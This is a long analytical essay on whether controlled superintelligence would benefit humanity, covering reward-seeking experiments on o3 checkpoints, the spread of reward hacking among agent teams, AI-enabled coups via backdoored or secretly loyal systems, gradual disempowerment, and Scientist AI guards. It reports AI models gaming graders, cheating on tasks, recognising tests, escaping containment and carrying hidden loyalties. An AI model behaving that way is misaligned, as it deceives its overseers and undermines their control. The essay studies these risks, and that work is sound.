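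Good behaviour in a test doesn't show what motivates a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, explains why. Developers train models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' work. One model might do what its developers want, and another might do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but differently when the grader is mistaken or absent.

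To tell them apart, the researchers further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to change what each believed. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would be no more likely to break the promise because the grader rewarded finishing the task.

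They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training, before any safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

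This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can instil aims nobody intended. In one way it also counts against their more pessimistic conclusion, because the researchers could detect and measure the problem. The versions they tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the effect varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that models sometimes recognise such a test and respond according to what the testers seem to want. A model better at recognising tests would therefore be harder to assess, even if its aims were no worse.

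Tests of single agents may also be a poor guide to how large groups behave, and people would probably run many copies of a superintelligence, or of the systems that help align it, at once. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

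Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, even with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that does well in a test like Gray Swan's could therefore behave much worse in a team, including a chain of AI overseers.

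Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system that could take control and knows it. No test of present models can reproduce that situation. Developers can simulate it, but a capable model may realise that the scenario is fictional. They can also study models that are too weak to take control, but those models have never had to choose between obeying people and successfully resisting them. Better tests and a better understanding of how models work inside could narrow this gap in the evidence, but closing it completely by experiment would require giving a system a real opportunity to take control.

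## If control succeeds, who gains?

If researchers could make a superintelligence do what its operators mean and stop when told, premise 4 would be true, but premise 5, that the gains reach humanity, could still be false. When Tegmark says that "we" could control superintelligence, the word covers both the people who give the orders and the people who escape their old limits. The first group might be a company's directors, a government or one official, while the second is supposed to be everyone.

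The same total gain can be worth very different amounts depending on who gets it. Economists often assume that doubling a person's income improves their life by the same amount whether they start rich or poor, so well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose 100 people each have an income of 1, and superintelligence raises their total income from 100 to 1,000.

| Who gets the growth | Owner's income | Income of each other person | Average change in well-being (ln of income) |
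|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10 | 10 | +2.30 |
| The system's owner | 901 | 1 | +0.07 |
| The owner, who also takes half of what the others had | 950.5 | 0.5 | −0.62 |

Total income rises tenfold in every row, but average well-being falls in the last one. Better control doesn't make the first row more likely. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out that an entirely obedient system could do great harm on the orders of a dictator or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

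### Rulers who need nobody's help

A ruler who sends soldiers to close a parliament needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out, and officials to keep taxes and electricity flowing afterwards. Any of them can refuse. If a coup depends on n groups of people, and each independently refuses with probability q, the chance that none refuses is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a ruler needs 20 groups to cooperate and each has a 10% chance of refusing, all of them cooperate only 12% of the time. If obedient AI replaces 15 of the groups, the figure rises to 59%, and if it replaces all 20, nobody is left to refuse. These figures assume that each group decides independently. In reality, soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but each role that AI takes over still leaves fewer people who could refuse.

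Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways this could happen in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears to serve the law while advancing a small group's plans. A whole AI workforce might descend from a few compromised systems and share the same loyalty.
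- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for political strategy, propaganda and finding weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote the report's warning that a single person might have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. They add that an engineer or a hacker could insert a backdoor and carry out a "snap coup".

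The same reasoning applies between countries. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds superintelligence could overpower everyone else. In this argument, the leading country first automates its AI research, which widens its lead. Its AI then designs missile defences, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or huge swarms of drones. Finally, the country disarms its rivals with little loss to itself and stops them from ever catching up. The doctrine assumes that the operators keep control of their system, so it takes premise 4 for granted.

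Whether a small lead would widen depends on the exponent r in the equation for self-improving AI, dA/dt = kA^r. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, but about five weeks (0.1 years) behind, with k = 0.5. If r is 1, the leader's AI always stays 5% more capable. If r is 2, the leader's AI is twice as capable after 1.9 years and six times as capable a month later. So the doctrine holds only if growth is faster than exponential, or if there is a weapon for which a small lead is enough. It also holds only if the rival can't copy, steal or buy what the leader has.

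Some proponents hope that a group of democracies will win and then share the benefits. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on the spread of the technology. But a country with such an advantage could later break the promise, and nobody could enforce it. The democracies might not stay democratic either, since whoever controlled the system would no longer have to fear courts or elections.

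The usual proposal for preventing a coup is to put checks on the people who operate the system. Suppose any dangerous use requires approval from three of five officials, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a coup. The chance that at least three are willing is under 1%, compared with 10% if one official decides alone. This works only if the officials are independent, and a leader who appoints all five can choose people who will agree. Developers could also train systems to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier should refuse an unlawful order. That would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide, as long as nobody could secretly retrain the system.

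### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures shape people's lives, and at present they serve human interests fairly well.
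2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less need to serve people, and strikes and boycotts lose much of their force.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich through automation, for example, can spend more on lobbying for further automation.
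6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and might eventually struggle to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and that consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies serve ordinary people largely because ordinary people have money, which most of them earn by working. If the economy grew tenfold while the share going to workers fell from 60% to 10%, workers' total income would rise by two-thirds. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, that income would buy only a sixth as much land as before. Workers could afford far more entertainment and still have trouble paying for a home.

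For states, the closest comparison is with oil-dependent countries, which political scientists call rentier states. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

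Norway is a counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, remained a democracy, and invests much of the revenue in a fund for present and future generations. But its institutions were already strong when it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegian workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive sudden oil wealth, but it isn't evidence that they would survive if the government no longer needed people at all.

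Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that destroyed the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to one another wouldn't depend on people in this way.

As in Aguirre's argument, competition between companies and between countries makes the process hard to stop. Economic growth could look excellent throughout, so ordinary statistics wouldn't give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring other things, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how complex laws have become.

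One answer is to give everyone a share in the AI economy, through investments or state payments. This would deal with the loss of wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would give the state economic power over citizens it no longer needed. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but if human work had no market value, losing an investment or a government payment could leave a person with nothing.

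*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to the paper, estimates that the process is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. The estimate is only a guess, but there is a good reason for it. If AI systems are loyal to people, those people can ask them for warnings and for help in keeping their influence.

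Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including many processes that reinforce one another and almost none that counteract them. Society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He isn't entirely reassured, since the resulting conflict could itself be very disruptive and might begin before the most advanced AI arrives.

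British history gives some support to both sides. The country's tax office still bears the king's name, although the king no longer decides what people pay, so formal authority can outlast real power. But monarchs noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it, so people losing their influence to AI would probably notice too.

Whether they could do anything about it depends on when they act. Workers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries won shorter hours partly by striking, which worked because employers needed them. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the early stages, while employers still need people's work, and weaker once AI can do that work and police the protests.

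Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that faithfully represent individuals and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. A million tenants could use them to agree on a common position in an afternoon, which would make organising much easier. But the tenants would still need something to bargain with, such as their rent or votes, so delegates would help most if people set them up before losing their other sources of power.

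### Dangerous knowledge

New discoveries could endanger even a society that shared power and wealth fairly. Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that a deep enough understanding of nature can always serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that made discoveries ten or a hundred times as fast would also find new dangers faster.

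His main worry is what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that a small group could use to cause a catastrophe. If N people or governments have such a technology, and each has a probability p of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten governments each have a 0.1% chance of using a dangerous technology in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1%, but if a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance, it is 63%. Nuclear weapons are closer to the first case because the material they need is scarce and governments guard it.

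Training AI to refuse dangerous requests might help for a while, but it would have to work for every capable system. Nielsen compares this effort to making matches that can't start a harmful fire. He describes a study in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open AI model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Armies and some companies will also want systems without such restrictions.

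Nobody knows whether any recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen thinks it very likely that superintelligence would find some, but he admits that this rests heavily on intuition, and that people with different expertise have very different intuitions. A convincing example is hard to give, because a danger that people can already describe doesn't take a superintelligence to discover. But scientists have missed serious dangers before. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. A superintelligence might have caught the mistake. Greater intelligence can therefore prevent some accidents, but it offers less protection when someone wants to cause harm.

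Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people have always dealt with new dangers as they arose, and would have superintelligence to help them. For example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He expects this to work well in the short term, but he questions its speed. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to billions of people.

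Defensive technology could narrow that gap. Nielsen's model is fire, which people control mainly through safer materials, alarms, building rules and fire brigades. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. In the example with a million people, a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would lower the yearly chance of a successful attack from 63% to about 1%.

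Companies will supply some of this safety themselves. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger about 50-fold in 50 years, partly because crashes are obvious and very expensive for them. But markets are bad at preventing harm that appears after decades or falls on other people, as with asbestos and carbon emissions. The same problem would arise if one company's AI made a dangerous discovery possible and a stranger later used it.

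Some of the remedies also conflict. Restricting the most powerful AI to a few trusted people lowers N but makes a coup easier, while giving many groups access does the reverse. Watching everyone for signs of an attack would also give the watchers a great deal of power.

### Which safeguards already exist

| Safeguard | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on operators | Courts, elections, soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders | Audits that can reliably find a secret loyalty in an AI system |
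| Broad ownership | Pension funds, Norway's oil fund, Alaska's yearly payment to residents | A share for people in every country that no government can cancel |
| AI that helps citizens coordinate | Assistants that companies build and control | Assistants that put the user first and can match those of states and companies |
| Defensive technology | Vaccines, fire codes, nuclear inspections | Worldwide detection of threats that doesn't give the watchers unchecked power |

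Broad ownership requires the fewest new institutions, at least within a country, because governments already know how to run public investment funds. Extending it across borders is much harder. A farmer in Malawi has no share in Norway's fund, and if a few countries owned the leading AI systems, most of humanity would depend on their generosity for a share of the gains.

The other safeguards need new technology as well as new institutions. For threat detection, Nielsen points to encryption that could let companies screen synthetic DNA orders without learning what customers are making, and similar methods for inspecting nuclear warheads without revealing their design. He says nobody is close to a full programme for making the world safe this way. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

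### Is greater capability always a gain?

If these safeguards worked and everyone shared in the results, people could do far more than they can now. Someone with malaria or no clean water would plainly be better off. It is less clear how much people who were already healthy, safe and rich would benefit.

Bostrom discusses this problem in *Deep Utopia*, where he calls such a future a "solved world". He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work but can still fill their time with worthwhile activities, from deep redundancy, in which many of those activities lose their point too. For example, a drug could give the benefits of exercise, a machine could put knowledge directly into the brain, and robots might raise children better than their parents do.

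Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also set goals that only their own effort can meet, such as reaching a summit on foot. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions, since a friend may want your company rather than that of a more entertaining machine. These answers make a solved world look much less empty, but none of them depends on having more capability, and some require people to choose not to use it.

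In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to measuring a mind by its capability. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be "superhuman" just because it solved problems faster. She argues that calling AI "superhuman" hides what people care about in being human and encourages them to undervalue their own agency.

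This objection counts against the idea that human limits consist mainly of "stupidity". Cruelty to one's family doesn't usually come from poor problem-solving, and a faster problem-solver might only help a cruel person be cruel more effectively. The objection doesn't apply to a cancer cure, which helps the patient regardless of what kind of system found it.

Another possible measure is what people would want on reflection. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Nobody knows how to work this out or whether people's wishes would agree. But if most people would want to keep running their own affairs, a future in which AI kept them healthy and rich while making every important decision would fall short by this measure.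 Kulveit and colleagues compare people in one version of that future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

By contrast, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so letting well-aligned AI make decisions could give them more effective control over what happens to them, and refusing could be a grave mistake. The two views are easier to reconcile if people can take the decisions back. A patient who lets a surgeon choose how to operate gives up some control to get a better result, but can still refuse the operation.

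## How much could be gained without superintelligence?

Tegmark's sentence compares two futures, one in which people stay limited by their own stupidity and one in which a controlled superintelligence frees them, but there may be others. If less dangerous kinds of AI could deliver most of the same gains, people could escape many of their limits without having to control anything more capable than themselves.

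Tegmark now argues for this option himself. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk to other researchers, he said of curing cancer, empowering people and travelling to the stars that "we can do so much of that with controllable tool AI". He also said that 95% of Americans prefer such tools to superintelligence, according to *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's AI-written summary of a talk he gave in Lisbon in 2025. That figure describes what people want, not how much of the benefit tools could bring.

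### Capability, generality and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates three properties of an AI system. Capability, which he calls intelligence, is how well it does cognitive tasks. Generality is how many kinds of task it can do and how well it adapts to new ones. Autonomy is how much it acts without people. He thinks the danger lies in combining high levels of all three, because such a system can replace people instead of helping them.

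| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Very high | Low, since it only predicts molecular shapes | Low, since researchers decide what to do with the shapes |
| Self-driving car | High | Low, since it only drives | High, since it steers without waiting for approval |
| General model that only answers questions | High | High | Low |
| General autonomous agent | High | High | High |

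A self-driving car can kill its passengers, but it can't copy itself to another computer or persuade the manufacturer not to recall it. Removing one property therefore reduces the risk of losing control, but it does less to prevent misuse. A terrorist could still use a narrow AI that could only design viruses, even if it waited for orders.

Aguirre would combine narrow tools with general models about as competent as people, and would require stronger guarantees of control as capability rises. He also accepts that humanity might later choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. So his disagreement with the companies building superintelligence is partly about what should come first.

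Tegmark would use the most powerful neural networks only to discover new algorithms, then deploy those algorithms as the kind of proven code he and Omohundro proposed. If Bengio invented a way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer. In tests Tegmark reported, AI wrote both the program and a valid proof for 82% of specifications in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

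AI has become much better at writing proofs since then, as the Riemann result shows. But developers have to train the powerful network before anyone can extract its knowledge. If that network were a superintelligence, they would still have to control it inside the laboratory.

### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting superintelligent abilities from a large collection of AI services, an approach he calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

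Suppose a hospital wanted a drug for a rare tumour. Under Drexler's scheme, the work might go as follows:

1. One service turns the request into a specification and asks the doctors about anything unclear.
2. Other services propose proteins to target and molecules that might block them.
3. Separately developed services look for flaws, such as signs that a molecule is poisonous.
4. The doctors choose among the options, using estimates of their costs, benefits and risks.
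5. If no service can do a necessary step, a development service builds and tests one that can.

Drexler uses translation to show that broad knowledge doesn't have to give an AI system broad goals. A superb AI translator might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, but would use all of it to turn one text into another. Training the system to translate well and efficiently would discourage computation on anything else.

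The same approach could speed up AI research. Drexler expects services to automate one research task after another, so that AI technology improves itself without any single system rewriting itself. People would concentrate on approving products for use in the world, and basic research on algorithms could run quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for those approvals.

Drexler also explains how a system could give excellent advice without manipulating the person who receives it. If developers reward an adviser for how patients fare, it has a reason to frighten doctors away from treatments it considers worse. Developers could instead reward it for the quality of each option, supposing that somebody chose it:

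E[result | option chosen]

Influencing the choice would then earn the adviser nothing. Drexler warns that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing rather than accurate.

A system can pursue open-ended goals even if each of its parts has a limited job, as a company made up of departments can pursue profit for decades. Drexler writes that researchers need to do more work on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among AI services, and he accepts that these services could help people build dangerous agents.

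Drexler also expected broad ability to come from coordinating narrower systems, whereas a single model can now translate, write code and prove theorems. Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote in a follow-up that language models had diverged far from what he anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well. He has a point, since companies do sell AI as a service and most agents work on tasks that a person has set. But these services are now narrow mainly because of how people use a model, and less because of what the model can do.

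### An AI that predicts and pursues nothing

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be capable and general but have no goals. It would output only probabilities and explanations, and would have no preference about what happened next.

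The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The weight of a theory T, given data D, is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

Here P(D | T) is how probable the data would be if the theory were true, and L is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so simple theories that fit the data count for most. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the machine averages over all the theories:

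P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a new drug equally well. The simpler theory gives the drug a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and the other gives it a 50% chance. The second theory takes three more bits to write, so it gets one-eighth the weight of the first. The combined risk is 8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 50%, or about 6.4%. A system that used only the simpler theory would report 1% and might let a dangerous trial go ahead.

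Researchers could use the same probabilities to choose experiments for which the leading theories predict different results. Bengio and colleagues think this could greatly speed up science without an AI that acts on its own. They also want to use Scientist AI to check the actions of less trustworthy agents and to help people build superintelligence more safely.

No computer can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate these sums, and its training might give it hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two safeguards. One is to separate claims from facts in the training data. If a company writes on its website that a drug is safe, the data record only that the company wrote this. The system has to estimate from all the evidence whether the drug is safe, so it learns to explain what people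 write instead of imitating it.

The other safeguard is never to reward the system for what its predictions cause. A published forecast that a bank will fail could start a panic that makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded the system for being right in such cases, it could learn to change the world to fit its predictions. Bengio and colleagues would train it only on a fixed set of data, and wouldn't choose between versions based on what happened after people used them.

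They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training, in any group with about the same level of error. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

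The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues suggest that R could be tiny, using the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If only 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one false belief about what is good for people could cause all the mistakes, and then the share might be close to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it also doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

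### How far Bengio's project has come

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build Scientist AI (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In January 2026 he said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). The formal safety argument followed in July. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million (Fortin 2026, *ALL IN 2026*).

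Funding and mathematical theory for Scientist AI have advanced faster than the evidence that it works. LawZero still describes the system as under development. The July paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts, but it gives no finished algorithm and leaves testing to future work. Its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists such agents as a current research direction.

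### Why tools might not stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are faster and more intelligent. Agents are faster because they don't wait for human approval, and that wait can cut a 50-fold speed-up to about eightfold.

An agent's intelligence advantage over a simple tool comes from choosing what to do next. It can decide which calculation to run, which data to learn from and which experiment to try, while the tool needs someone to make those choices. Drexler would reply that services can make such choices within a bounded task. He also thinks competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to an AI, since they can take its advice and still decide for themselves.

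Events since then support Branwen's view of what companies will build. Bengio told Goldman that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", and that agents' abilities have grown exponentially. Companies have continued building agents despite serious failures. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. This shows that the market rewards autonomy, but not that a society that restricted autonomy would lose most of the benefits. A business may badly want an agent that earns money without supervision, for instance, even if much of that money comes at its competitors' expense.

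Generality may be harder to give up. Aguirre argues that developers can probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any well-defined task, because they can score its attempts. But some breakthroughs begin when someone notices a task that nobody had defined. Training a system only to predict protein shapes would not have led it to look for a gene-editing method like CRISPR. The general models of 2026 have also produced results in mathematics that no narrow system had. Both points count against relying on narrow tools alone, but not against Aguirre's broader proposal, which includes general models.

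The same results are the best evidence that people can gain a great deal without superintelligence. None of the models that produced them meets Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. Anthropic's model worked without human input while it found its algorithm for 3-SAT, but it produced an argument that people could check. The mathematical work depended much more on letting the AI think for a long time than on letting it act in the world.

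But developers can turn a general model into an agent with a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries out that action and feeds back the result. Bengio and colleagues recognise that someone could do this with Scientist AI, even though the goal would be in the program and the person who wrote it, not in the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from each action and block those that are too risky. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, while separate checks and operational controls protect against the predictor's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues add that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches.

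Small risks can also add up. If the guard allows any action with up to a 0.01% chance of disaster, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit has almost a 10% chance of causing one. The July paper therefore says developers must separately establish that a whole series of actions is safe. No guard helps if a thief or a careless owner removes it, so keeping tools as tools depends on who has access to them as well as on how they work.

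### Goals that might need superintelligence

Tools may not be enough to reach some goals. If Haldane was right that human brains can't understand everything in the universe, people might be unable to ask the right questions or use the answers, however good their tools were. A country that faced a hostile superintelligence might also need its own to defend itself, though that is a reason to stop anybody from building one in the first place.

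Ageing is a harder example to judge. A cure might require tracking thousands of interacting processes in a way that no team of people with tools could manage. But nobody knows whether it does, or whether a superintelligence would find one. Supporters of tools should therefore not assume that tools can achieve every goal, nor should critics count everything people hope for as a benefit that only superintelligence would bring.

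### What "most of the benefits" would mean

Nobody has measured what share of the benefits tools could deliver, and the share would depend on when one measured it. In Luuk's model of experiments, a superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast as an ordinary researcher. By the same formula, a tool that raised the researcher's chance of deliberately picking the best hypothesis from 10% to 50% would make the researcher 2.9 times as fast. A fifty-year programme would then take about 17 years with the tool and about ten with the superintelligence. After 11 years only the superintelligence would have finished, but after 18 years both would have produced the same result.

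The claim is most plausible where intelligence isn't the main limit. If patients must wait years for a drug trial no matter who designed the drug, a superintelligence has little advantage over a good tool. Doubts about premise 1 therefore strengthen the case for tools. But if premise 1 is right and extra intelligence keeps removing obstacles, including the need for slow trials, tools could fall much further behind superintelligence.

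To show that tools can bring most of the benefits, their supporters would need to say which benefits they are counting and by what date. They would also need to test people using restricted systems against more autonomous agents on the same research problems, over years rather than hours, and find that the people achieved most of what the agents did. The gap would have to stay small as models improved, because a comparison with today's agents can't show what a superintelligence would add. Owners would also have to keep the restrictions in place despite competition, since a tool they soon turn into an agent doesn't show that people can have the gains without the risk.

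## How should the gains be weighed against the risk of losing control?

About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to roughly 0.76% of the world's population each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the daily figure to argue that going without superintelligence is also dangerous. If a controlled superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each year without it would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, but a launch that went wrong could kill everyone.

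### The break-even point for people now alive

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability p and otherwise end most deaths. A person alive today then has a 1 − p chance of reaching the safer world. If people wait a year and use the time to lower the risk by d, that chance becomes

(1 − 0.0076) × (1 − p + d)

because 0.76% of them die during the wait. Waiting improves the chance if d is more than about

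0.0076 × (1 − p)

| Risk of catastrophe today | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Share of the risk that has to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 percentage points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.61 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.8% |

At a risk of 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk to 19.4%. At a risk of 1%, the research would have to cut the risk by three-quarters to justify the same wait.

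Both assumptions affect the result. If success only halved the death rate, cutting a 20% risk by about 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify the wait, because delay would lead to fewer avoidable deaths, while a catastrophe would still kill everyone. If a catastrophe spared some people, the risk would have to fall further.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during surgery but will die before long without it. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

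His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Success would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Launching immediately then gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

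The limit also depends on each person's chance, s, of getting the longer life. Their average after a successful launch is 40 + 1,360s years. With s at 10%, the limit is still 77%, but at 1% it drops to 25%. A low s could mean that the treatment probably can't exist, or that only the rich can get it. If premise 5 fails, the risk worth taking is therefore lower, even if control works perfectly.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has dropped to

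(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table combines launch risks from this formula with Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
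| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very slowly, people gain little by waiting, and if it falls very fast, a short wait gives them most of the benefit. If the risk falls 10% a year, the best policy is to launch when the chance that the AI kills everyone is 19%.

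The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it assumes that 2.5% die each year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. People may have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. Using the actual rate in the same formula lengthens the best wait in the 20% column from eight months to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

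Bostrom tries other assumptions on the same case, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many, they should wait just over a year.

Bostrom's main advice comes from a version of his analysis in which safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can test the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the following five years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts it to about 10%. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build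 the system quickly and then pause before using it widely. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

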